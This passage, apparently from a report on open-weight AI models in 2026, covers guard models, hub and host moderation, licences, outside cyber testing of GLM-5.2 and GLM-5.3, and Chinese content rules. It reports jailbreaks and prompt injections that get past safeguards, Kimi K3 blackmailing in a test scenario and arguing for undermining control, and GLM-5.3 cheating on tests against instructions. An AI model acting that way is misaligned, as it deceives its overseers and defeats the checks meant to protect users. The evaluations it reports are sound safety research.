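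Three per cent is three times the false-alarm rate in the example above. If most of the changes were from safe to unsafe, Amharic speakers would have far more harmless requests blocked than French speakers. *CREST* (2025) tries to reduce such gaps by training a small guard on 13 widely used languages, chosen to represent groups that together cover 100 languages. A deployer with many users in one language would still be wise to have fluent speakers test the guard first.

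### Long agent tasks

An agent can do harm through a series of steps that each look ordinary. The hospital's assistant might open a list of patients, save it as a file and email the file to an outside address. A guard that reads only the current command may approve all three steps, because staff often send attachments and the last command doesn't show what the file contains.

Older tests mostly missed this problem because they were short. *AgentDoG* (2026) notes that conversations in one earlier benchmark averaged about five turns, and introduces a guard trained to judge an agent's whole record. It uses 500 records from *ATBench* (2026), half of them unsafe. Some contain a delayed trigger, where the cause appears long before the harm.

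*SciTrace* (2026) gave an AI system for scientific research a check on sequences of tool calls, which raised the share of safe tool use from 78.1% to 92.5%. The check caught 63 of 80 harmful combinations that had escaped the existing safeguards, but it missed more than a third of those in information science.

A guard that judges a completed record has the most context but acts too late to stop the email. The hospital could instead have the guard reread the record so far before each command, but this takes much more computation. If a task has 100 steps of 500 tokens each, reading every step once takes 50,000 tokens, while rereading the full history each time takes about 2.5 million. A streaming guard avoids rereading by saving its earlier computation, but a long record can still exceed the length a guard can handle. Mistral trained Shieldstral on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, and this task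 would pass that length before it was two-thirds done. For the most serious actions, such as sending patient data outside the hospital, a fixed rule or a person's approval is more dependable.

### New policies and conflicting verdicts

To test how well guards apply unfamiliar rules, Calvi and colleagues wrote 52 categories of harm that did not match those in Shieldstral's training. The guard checks for one category at a time, and half of the examples break a similar rule instead. A text about kidnapping, for instance, should not count as physical violence. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored 94.1 and Shieldstral 91.3. On the broad category of cybercrime, Llama Guard 4 scored 4.0 and gpt-oss-safeguard 98.0.

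The test requires distinctions that a guard with fixed categories was never meant to make, so Llama Guard's score doesn't mean that it fails to detect cybercrime. The test may also favour Shieldstral, because the researchers used the same method to write the test and the model's artificial training pairs, though with different language models. The flexible guards had weak spots too. gpt-oss-safeguard scored only 65.0 on attacks against groups of people, where Shieldstral scored 93.9. A guard with a good average may therefore still apply the rule a deployer cares about most poorly.

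Two guards with the same policy may still give different verdicts. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), four general-purpose models judged the same items, and pairs of them agreed on between 63% and 88% of verdicts. Rewording the policy without changing its meaning also reversed some verdicts, and the affected items differed between models. These differences make it harder for a deployer to swap one guard for another, but they support combining guards from different makers.

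*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found that rewording the instructions made about as much difference as changing the model. Agreement across 12 set-ups averaged 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Neither experiment shows which verdicts were correct. A deployer can find out only by having people label a few hundred of its own conversations and comparing their labels with the verdicts. It should repeat the comparison whenever it rewrites the policy.

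Guards are also language models, so strangers can write text meant to change their verdicts. Meta warns that such attacks could bypass Llama Guard 4. OpenAI found that the gpt-oss-safeguard models were often worse than the original gpt-oss models at following their instructions when a user tried to override them. OpenAI tested the models as chatbots, so they may resist such attempts better or worse when classifying text.

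### Deployers who leave the guard out

All these guards work only if the deployer chooses to use them. Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* explains that Mistral doesn't offer the guard as a service, so the deployer has to run it. OpenAI leaves it to developers to decide "how, if at all" to use gpt-oss-safeguard's conclusions. A hospital has good reasons to run a guard, since it is responsible for its patients' data and for what its staff do with the assistant, but an extortionist with a private copy of the same model has no reason to install one.

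Better guards would not change this. They could make an open model safe enough for a hospital, school or bank to offer to the public, but they would still do nothing about the most dangerous users of the same weights. Those users are easiest to moderate when they lack the hardware to run a large model themselves and have to rent access from a company that runs a guard for all its customers.

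## Model hubs and hosting companies: moderation after the weights spread

After Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July 2026, people could use the model through Moonshot's service, rent access from another company, or download it from the model hub Hugging Face and run it themselves. Control over the model differs between these routes.

| Where the model is | Who can see requests | Who can refuse service | Who can remove the model |
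|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's service | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| A model hub | Nobody; the hub sees only downloads | The hub, or an uploader who restricts downloads | The hub or uploader, from that site only |
| Another company's servers | The host, if it scans or stores text | The host | The host, from its own servers only |
| A private machine | The owner | The owner | The owner |

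Some companies appear in more than one row. Hugging Face, for example, also runs models for customers, and when it does, it can moderate requests like any other host.

### What Hugging Face removes

*The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of open-model adoption, calls Hugging Face the primary destination for open models. NVIDIA agreed in September 2026 to buy the company for $12.9 billion and promises to keep the hub open to models from every developer. It says the hub has more than 3 million models and 18 million users.

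Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) allows the company to remove anything at its sole discretion. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, the company bans illegal content and all sexual material involving minors. ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* adds non-consensual sexual content and the exposure of private information to the list. Hugging Face can disable a model or suspend an account, and users can challenge its decisions.

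These rules are harder to apply to a model than to a photograph, because a moderator can see what a photograph shows but usually has to run a model to find out what it will produce. Asking each of 3 million models 100 test questions would mean generating and grading 300 million replies. Casper and colleagues note that hubs can struggle to identify the models that break their rules. Hugging Face has uploads scanned for malicious code, according to eSafety's *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator. The scan protects people from infected files but doesn't test whether a model would write malware on request.

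GitHub bans software projects that are designed for or promote certain abuses of AI, such as making sexual images of people without their consent. To judge a project's purpose, it considers how the project is configured and marketed. Moderators can often do this without running anything, but they may miss a harmful model with a bland description.

Hugging Face also relies on users to report problems. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, a report about a model opens a public discussion, so other users can add evidence, but the uploader can read it too. In an older statement, Hugging Face says it may make a high-risk model less visible, ask the owner to make it private, restrict downloads or disable access.

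People must give information or accept terms before downloading a "gated" model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) explains that they often need only share a username and email address with the model's author, although some authors ask for more. The author gets a record of who downloaded the model, but an email address is weak proof of identity, and anyone who downloads the weights can pass them on.

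Enforcement has been uneven. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that Hugging Face removed models that imitated the Chinese president but kept similar models of Joe Biden. According to OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes*, the research group AI Forensics found in 2026 that seven of nine image-editing tools on the hub would produce fake nude images without any attempt to get around safeguards.

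When one hub bans models, users can also copy them to another. In May 2025, the image-model hub Civitai announced that it would ban models of real people, and users copied them to Hugging Face before the deadline. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes this as an organised effort to archive them.

### Copies with the safeguards removed

Text models spread similarly. 10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, counted 3,471 models on Hugging Face whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed, all published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It also found 8,164 compressed copies of these models, about 2.4 per model. The counts are approximate because 10a Labs used a language model to classify the entries and did not check its accuracy against human judgements.

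Hugging Face still hosts thousands of models whose safeguards have been removed, so it evidently does not consider that alone sufficient reason to delete a model. Such models have legitimate uses, such as research on misuse or analysis of malware that an ordinary model refuses to examine. The hub's "Not For All Audiences" label makes visitors click through a warning but does not stop them from downloading the model, and *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found the label on only 16.5% of 11,598 such models.

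Deleting an original upload would leave the copies in other accounts. Hugging Face's terms give each user an irrevocable licence to copy public material through its services. When an account closes, the company tries to delete that account's files within 90 days, but not copies that other users have made.

Hugging Face could have more effect by acting against the accounts that republish models. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts producing altered models, but three accounts had published 52% of the compressed copies. One of the three, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from the hub, which removed about 11% of the compressed copies counted, at least temporarily. 10a Labs says the models persist elsewhere but does not report how many of the 936 are still available.

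Removing a model from Hugging Face does not remove it from Chinese hubs such as Alibaba's ModelScope, which matter especially to users in China because the country has blocked Hugging Face. There is little public evidence about how ModelScope treats altered copies, and 10a Labs did not include it in the count. A Chinese hub must follow Chinese content law, but it could promptly remove politically sensitive models and still leave up models that help with hacking.

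### What a host adds

A host can moderate more than a hub can because it handles each request. Amazon Bedrock began offering K3 on 21 September 2026, according to *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* (吕, 2026). AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes classifiers that look for harmful content in requests and replies, and says AWS may run them on other companies' models. In a newer version for its European cloud, AWS says only that Bedrock "may use" automated detection and that what Bedrock stores depends on the model. A business cannot tell from this whether AWS is checking a particular conversation with K3.

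Microsoft offers K3 through a smaller company, Fireworks AI. TechNode's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reports that Microsoft handles identity, billing and governance while Fireworks runs the model. According to Microsoft's *FW-Kimi-K3*, customer data leaves Microsoft's systems and falls under different rules. Microsoft can therefore refuse a customer, but Fireworks is better placed to inspect what the customer asks K3 to do. With the work split this way, each company could assume that the other is checking for misuse.

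Together AI, another specialist host, advertises that it runs Kimi models on American infrastructure and keeps no customer data by default. A hospital would welcome that privacy, but a host that keeps no conversations has much less evidence for detecting patterns of misuse or investigating complaints.

### One model on two services

*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), conducted for Anzen Research, compares K3 on Moonshot's service with the same official weights on Together AI and reports large differences. Moonshot's service had a filter and K3's reasoning mode switched on, while the Together version had neither.

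| Result | Moonshot: filter and reasoning | Together: no filter or reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless questions refused | 70% | 4% |
| Harmful questions refused | 98% | 86.5% |
| Blackmail in a fictional workplace scenario | 4% | 22–26% |
| Honesty score when the model has a reason to mislead (maximum 1) | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Attempts at persuasion on topics that involve undermining control | 7% | 95% |

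Because the services differed in both filtering and reasoning, the audit cannot show how much of each difference in results came from the filter. Testing K3 on Together with reasoning switched on would have helped separate the two effects. Reasoning might explain much of the honesty result in particular, since a model that works through a question first may answer it differently.

The refusals are easier to attribute. Moonshot's service returned an empty reply to most of the harmless questions. A model that declines normally writes something, so the empty replies suggest that the filter blocked the exchange. The service also returned nothing for 93% of the harmless items on WMDP, the biology and security test. The exact percentages need confirmation, because refusal figures in an appendix to the audit are hard to reconcile with the main results.

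If the filter caused the difference in refusals, it would have stopped about 12 more harmful requests and 66 more harmless ones in a set of 100 of each. The harmless questions in this test are meant to resemble dangerous ones, so ordinary users would have fewer harmless requests blocked. A security analyst might have many blocked, and would then have a good reason to change hosts. Together advertises that most teams can switch to its service by changing one line of code, and an extortionist could switch just as easily.

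### A vendor's case for guardrails

The hosting company Ubicloud commissioned Superagent to study a similar question. The resulting *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) compares the three open models with Claude Opus 4.8. Superagent first ran standard safety tests. It then had an AI agent try about a dozen attacks on each model in each of five areas, adapting when they failed. In this second round, harmful or secret material in a model's written reasoning counted as a failure even if the final answer was safe.

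| Model | Standard tests | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.0 | 90.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 93.8 | 58.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 93.6 | 50.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.9 | 35.3 |

Higher scores mean safer models. The study is useful evidence that standard tests can miss serious weaknesses, although its attack samples were small and the agent chose different attacks for each model. Superagent attributes Claude's advantage mainly to Anthropic's guardrails, but acknowledges that this is an interpretation. The support for it is weak because Superagent did not test any model both with and without guardrails, and Claude's own training may have made it more resistant. The scoring also gave no credit when a provider blocked a request before it reached the model, so some of the protection from guardrails would not have counted.

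Ubicloud has a commercial interest in the subject, and its study ends by recommending custom guardrails for open models. Better evidence comes from tests that change only the guardrails, such as Concordia AI's evaluation of V4-Pro. The Ubicloud study also cites Anthropic's finding that its input and output classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

Moonshot's service blocked only three of the study's standard test prompts for Kimi K2.6. A few weeks later, Agarwal found that the service returned nothing for most of the harmless questions sent to K3. The tests and models differed, but the contrast suggests that a company should check how a host filters the particular model it plans to use.

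### What licences can forbid

A licence still applies when people run the weights without a host's filter, but few licences for open models restrict harmful use. The MIT and Apache licences let people use, alter and redistribute a model for any purpose if they meet conditions such as keeping the copyright notice. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, notes that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 licence added only one requirement to the MIT licence, which was that very large businesses display the model's name.

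K3's licence is stricter, but the stricter terms are mainly about money. A company that sells access to models must sign an agreement with Moonshot AI before using K3 commercially if its group has revenue above $20 million over any 12 months. Businesses that use the model only internally are exempt, as are people who reach it through a certified host. The licence's only limit on harmful use is that users must obey applicable laws. It explicitly permits fine-tuning and redistribution, so someone could train away K3's refusals and publish the result without breaking the licence.

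Some developers add an acceptable-use policy that lists forbidden purposes, as Meta does for its Llama models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) describes these policies as setting norms, model cards as informing users, and licences as the legal layer. It proposes strengthening all three.

To enforce such a ban, a developer would have to discover the breach, identify the user and bring a claim in a court with jurisdiction over them. This is feasible against a cloud company or a hospital, but much harder against an anonymous extortionist with a private copy. A developer might have more success against redistribution. If its licence prohibited removing safeguards, it could send a hub a copyright notice to try to get altered copies taken down. Hugging Face lets an uploader contest such a notice, after which the claimant has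 14 US business days to take legal action. The MIT, Apache and K3 licences provide no such ground because they permit modification.

Moonshot has more influence over K3's commercial hosts. According to Interconnected's *Kimi’s Tightrope*, almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds the $20 million threshold. Moonshot could therefore make filters or misuse reports a condition of its agreements with them, though its public licence does not require either. Its talks with cloud companies have reportedly focused on money. China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Moonshot wanted up to 30% of the revenue from K3-related services.

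These agreements also give governments something to regulate. Interconnected argues that American officials could restrict a business deal with Moonshot more easily than a free download, which might legally count as a transfer of information.

### How much use a host can moderate

Large models are hard to run privately, mainly because they need so much memory. For a model with N billion parameters stored at b bits each, the weights take up about N × b / 8 gigabytes. At four bits, K3's 2,800 billion parameters need about 1,400 gigabytes, while a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 4 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop. Outlook Business' *China’s Moonshot seeks revenue-sharing deals with US tech giants* reports that analysts expect few users to run K3 themselves.

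Compression weakens this limit, but not enough to run K3 on a laptop. At two bits per parameter, K3's weights would take up 700 gigabytes and need nine 80-gigabyte graphics cards, and the model would probably perform worse. Improvements in small models weaken the limit more. Thinking Machines described Inkling-Small as comparable to Inkling at a quarter of the size, so a skill that now requires a cluster may later run on one machine. People who alter models already favour small ones. In 10a Labs' count, 41% of the entries had between 3 and 8 billion parameters.

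Nobody can calculate from public download counts what share of a model's use passes through a host, because one download might sit unused on a laptop or serve a million customers. Most use of K3 and models of similar size probably goes through companies that could moderate it, because few people have the hardware to run them. For models that fit on a laptop, a much larger share of use likely happens where no company can moderate it. A well-funded group can also rent chips and install a large model itself. The company that owns the chips can end the rental, but may never see the requests.

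A host that can moderate may choose not to, as Together's unfiltered version of K3 shows. A strict filter on one service does little to stop someone seeking help with a crime if another host offers the same weights without one.

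## Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3: outside testing of released models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, governments, researchers and competitors can test it without permission. In the second half of 2026, several did so with two models from Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu AI. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June and announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The tests suggest each was the best open model at hacking when it came out, and that its safeguards did little to stop it helping with attacks. People disagree about how much real harm has followed.

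### GLM-5.2 on a government's servers

CAISI, the American government's testing body, downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI added no filters, so the results show what anyone would get from an unmodified download. Having the weights also let CAISI choose its tests freely. Two weeks later, Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests CAISI could run on Kimi K3, whose weights were not yet public.

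| Model | ExploitBench | Capture-the-flag puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

For these capability tests, CAISI used versions of the American models without their system-level safeguards. When CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with K3 later in July, GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench, slightly higher than in the earlier test, so a difference of two or three points between models means little.

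CAISI also converts such scores into a lag in months. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and fits these numbers to the results so that a model's chance of solving a task is

1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

On CAISI's charts, a 400-point rise in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points better should solve it 91% of the time. GLM-5.2's cybersecurity ability was close to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, so GLM-5.2 was about four months behind. The method simplifies hacking skill to a single quantity. GLM-5.2 scored about four-fifths as high as Opus 4.8 on the puzzles but little more than half as high on ExploitBench, which requires a model to build an attack from a known flaw.

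Private companies got mixed results. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), the security firms Graphistry and Semgrep found that GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at investigating incidents and finding flaws, at roughly half the running cost. In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the model did best on short technical tasks. It solved three tasks that required several exploitation steps and a new approach after the first one failed.

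### Tasks that GLM-5.2 did not refuse

The non-profit SaferAI tested whether GLM-5.2 would help with offensive hacking and with dual-use biology, which could serve either medicine or weapons. The model refused none of the tasks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark with it. SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in hacking and biology, though the refusals leave the hacking comparison with Opus incomplete.

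CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. It still refused most when CAISI used the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks, which often made the replies less detailed. But the model never refused when CAISI gave it ten ExploitBench tasks and the tools to carry them out, although each task could run to 300 turns.

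The two results are compatible, because GLM-5.2's tuning appears to respond much more to a stated bad purpose than to the task itself. A request to build an exploit looks the same whether it comes from a security team or a criminal. Refusing all such requests would hurt defenders, as Hugging Face found when commercial American models refused to analyse malicious code from a break-in at the company. A closed service can partly solve this by checking who its customers are, but a developer that publishes its model's weights cannot check who runs them.

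In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested. The American models had their service guardrails on in these tests, so the difference may come as much from filters as from tuning. CAISI did not test versions of GLM-5.2 with the refusals removed, and describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

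CAISI also ran a test more relevant to a hospital that wants to use GLM-5.2 as an assistant, checking whether instructions hidden in emails, calendar events and documents could hijack the model and make it work for an attacker. None of 31 publicly available attacks succeeded. An automated search for stronger attacks needed more attempts against GLM-5.2 than against other open models, but fewer than against the closed American ones. The hospital would still have to supply its own access controls, logging, monitoring and testing, as eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out.

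CAISI notes that Z.ai reported no results of its own on hacking, hijacking or safeguards. According to The Next Web, the company published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 and did not answer TechCrunch's questions. Axios got no reply in June either. This is a poor record for a company that co-wrote, with Concordia AI, a framework that asks developers to simulate tampering and give auditors full access.

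### What Z.ai disclosed about GLM-5.3

Z.ai was more open about GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports the company's warning that the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* describes a "trusted access" programme that limited the most sensitive functions to selected partners and verified users during that period. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying open weights.

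Z.ai said it had protected GLM-5.3 by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training the model to reject malicious tasks. People who download the model get only the last of these protections. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary guardrails with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which permanently require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws.

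Axios reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically for cyber tasks, although the title of Z.ai's announcement called the model's cyber capabilities "emergent", a word that usually describes skills a developer did not train for directly. Two months later, Moonshot, by contrast, removed security material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's later training.

Z.ai promoted capability scores at the launch. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) lists 84.5% on CyberGym, a test based on flaws in real software, where Claude Mythos 5 had scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, up from 21.4% for GLM-5.2. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), explains that the company ran ExploitBench inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and combined everything the model had achieved on each task across three revisions. CAISI had used different supporting software for GLM-5.2, so the increase does not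 purely measure improvement in the model.

### What outsiders measured after the release

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, a few weeks after the weights came out. It called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and estimated that the model trailed the leading American systems by about four months, roughly the same lag as GLM-5.2.

Anthropic followed on 29 September with *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which compared the model with Claude Mythos Preview, from April. GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7%), according to *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026). If the attempts were independent, the difference could easily be due to chance, and GLM-5.3's true rate could plausibly be anything from about six points below Mythos Preview's to three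 points above it. Repeated attempts at the same flaw would make the comparison less certain.

Anthropic's result fits CAISI's estimate quite well, since Mythos Preview was between four and five months old when Z.ai published the weights. But Anthropic's result covers only one skill. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that Irregular found a much larger gap in tests of longer attacks. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment whose scenarios were not identical. GLM-5.3 got into protected services, moved through networks and coordinated work on several machines, and it refused none of the offensive tasks.

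Japan's AI Safety Institute also compared GLM-5.3 with its predecessor and published a detailed report on 30 October. The main finding, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), was that the model's ability to develop attack code had more than doubled.

Irregular also found that, in separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reached correct answers by reproducing code from memory after testers had told it not to. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) distinguishes these tests from the multi-stage attacks, so the cheating does not invalidate the three successes. It could still inflate scores on public tests whose solutions are online. Z.ai blocked most websites during its ExploitBench runs to prevent cheating, but that would not stop a model from recalling a solution it had seen in training.

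In Anthropic's misuse testing, Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of cases, depending on the simulated test. The same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. CAISI had found GLM-5.2 fairly resistant to public jailbreaks, but the two evaluations used different models, requests and techniques, so they do not show that Z.ai's tuning had become weaker.

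### Anthropic's interest in the result

Anthropic sells access to closed models and competes with a cheaper one that anyone can download, so it gains if customers and governments come to see open models as dangerous. OpenAI, its main American competitor, has a similar interest. Three days after the GLM-5.3 announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also warned about open models with advanced hacking skills. Lawfare cites one unnamed source close to the Trump administration who claims that leading AI companies or their allies lobby every three to five months for a ban on open-weight models.

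That is a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere. Z.ai's own scores agree with Anthropic's assessment but are not much help, because Z.ai wants customers to believe that its model rivals Anthropic's. A high estimate of GLM-5.3's hacking ability suits both companies. The findings of CAISI, Irregular and the Japanese institute are better evidence, and they support Anthropic's claims about the model's general level of skill. Irregular's tests also support the claim that the model seldom refuses.

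The comparison with Claude is less reliable because Anthropic chose the attacks, judged its own product, and may have trained Claude's defences against similar techniques. Other closed models have done badly in outside tests. According to The Next Web, the non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks that got past the safeguards of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5.

Fasano and colleagues also conclude that GLM-5.3's lax safeguards significantly increase malicious users' hacking ability. Better safety tuning would have helped against casual misuse, but a skilled group could have trained it away. Much of the increase therefore comes from publishing a model this capable, and would have occurred even if Z.ai had tuned the model as carefully as Anthropic tunes Claude.

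Some people with no product to sell share the concern. In *a year to fix security*, the software developer jyn acknowledges Anthropic's financial motive but thinks the company is right in this case. jyn had already warned that the cheaper GLM-5.3-Flash made dangerous hacking skill available to anyone.

### Lambert's reply and the missing attacks

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, answered Anthropic on 6 October in "The cyber risk discourse is broken". According to Blanco's summary, Lambert argued that GLM-5.3's weights had been public for more than a month without anyone publicly attributing a serious attack to the model. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The Reuters report that AsiaOne carried three weeks later described simulated attacks and named no real victim either.

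How much the silence proves depends on how likely an attack would have been to come to light. Let p be the probability, before looking at the record, that someone has used the model in a serious attack. Let d be the probability that the public would know about it by now if someone had. After finding no reports, the probability that there has been an attack is

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Suppose someone starts at p = 50%. A clean record should lower that to 17% if d is 80%, but only to 47% if d is 10%.

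There are good reasons to think d is low. A victim's investigators may recover the attacker's code without being able to tell which model wrote it. Investigations can take months, and some victims keep quiet. An attacker who runs a private copy also leaves no record of conversations with a provider. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* cites two cases of AI-assisted hacking that Anthropic documented, including the first espionage campaign run largely by AI. Anthropic could describe those cases because the attackers had used its service, but no company could write the same report about a private copy of GLM-5.3.

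Lambert's point is much stronger against a prediction of immediate, widespread damage. A sudden wave of break-ins at hospitals and banks would be hard to miss, even if nobody could identify the model behind it. Anyone who expected one within weeks of the release should now be less confident. But criminals need time to build tools around a new model, and a state that used it for espionage would try to hide it. The absence of reports in the first month is also not a reason to expect the same from later, more capable models.

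Anthropic and Lambert disagree less about the facts than the titles of their articles suggest. Fasano and colleagues describe a capability that attackers can now get, while Lambert observes that the attacks have not come to light. Both can be right if attackers are slow to use the capability to do damage, or if something other than software skill limits them.

### From a test score to a real attack

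Benchmarks leave out much of an attacker's work. ExploitBench gives the model a known flaw and the patch that fixes it, but an attacker who wants to use an undisclosed flaw has to find it first. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) notes that CyberGym also does not measure the ability to find undisclosed flaws. It cites the CyberGym paper, in which people who checked 759 AI-triggered crashes by hand confirmed only nine previously unknown flaws.

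A working exploit is only one part of a crime. Saxe, who led security evaluation at Meta and has since co-founded a security company, describes an underground economy of people who sell access to networks, move money and trade in attack tools. No single task is the bottleneck for most of this economy, so a model that excels at one task may not change much. But Saxe expects private AI agents to help with many tasks at once, with one criminal supervising a team of hacking agents from the first break-in onwards. Benchmarks that score one task at a time would be a poor guide to such changes and could overstate or understate them.

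According to 4o4-ai's *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Lambert had made a related argument about Mythos earlier in 2026, that downloading a model's weights does not reproduce its real-world performance without the computing power and tools to run it. The computing power is a modest obstacle for GLM-5.2. Irregular gives the model's size as 750 billion parameters, which at four bits each take up 375 gigabytes and fit in the memory of five 80-gigabyte graphics cards. A criminal group could easily rent those. The tools matter more, and people with experience of real operations will build better ones.

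The added risk also depends on what attackers could already do. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) observes that researchers can find many of the flaws that Mythos finds without such a model. That applies to experts who have the time, whereas the worry about open models is mainly about people who lack the expertise. State hackers have the expertise, but ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse Now* reports that Saxe expects them to further train models such as GLM and Kimi into cyber weapons worth billions of dollars. None of the published tests of GLM-5.3 measured what such training could achieve, although OpenAI had tried it on gpt-oss a year earlier.

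Saxe also gives reasons for doubting the worst forecasts. Experts have predicted a "cyber Pearl Harbor" since the early 2000s, but none has happened. Saxe also thinks AI has so far helped defenders more than attackers, partly because it finds so many flaws for them to fix.

### What defenders have done with the models

Z.ai and its partners, including Tsinghua University and the security firm Qi An Xin, used GLM-5.3 to search real software for flaws before the weights came out. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that they found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects. Z.ai rated 1,097 as medium severity or higher, and some were about 40 years old. Fasano and colleagues credit Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders early use of Mythos Preview, with more than 10,000 flaws. Both counts come from the models' developers, and neither includes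 how many flaws have been fixed.

Z.ai also launched OpenVuln, a service that scans a customer's code with GLM-5.3. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) suggests that the model could make such scans much cheaper.

The best-documented use of either model in a real incident was defensive. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in to its own systems. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. The public record probably overrepresents successful defences, because defenders have good reason to publicise their successes and attackers have good reason to hide theirs.

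Once released, weights cannot be recalled, whatever tests find or governments decide about future releases. Lawfare concludes that governments should plan for everyone having a model at the level of Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and put more effort into securing their own systems than into keeping such models out of the wrong hands. According to jyn, the hard part is now installing fixes rather than finding flaws. A supplier may write a patch within a day of learning about a flaw, but a hospital may have to wait weeks for a chance to restart the machines that need it.

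## Kimi K2.5 and its rivals: national content rules in safety tuning

The law and politics of a developer's home country partly determine which replies count as safe. A Chinese developer that serves the public must stop its model from undermining the state as well as from helping to build a weapon. If it does this through training, anyone who downloads the weights gets the political restrictions along with the rest of the safety tuning. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 between K2 Thinking and K2.6, two models whose political behaviour outsiders have tested. K2 Thinking agreed with official Chinese positions much more often in Chinese than in English. K2.6 helped organise a petition in a Canadian city but did not help with the same petition in China.

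### What Chinese rules ask of a model

China's main rules for generative AI are the Interim Measures of 2023. As Pan and Xu explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), the Measures require AI systems to uphold "core socialist values". The Measures also ban content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security, or harms the nation's image. A company whose service could sway public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launch. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services had done so, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

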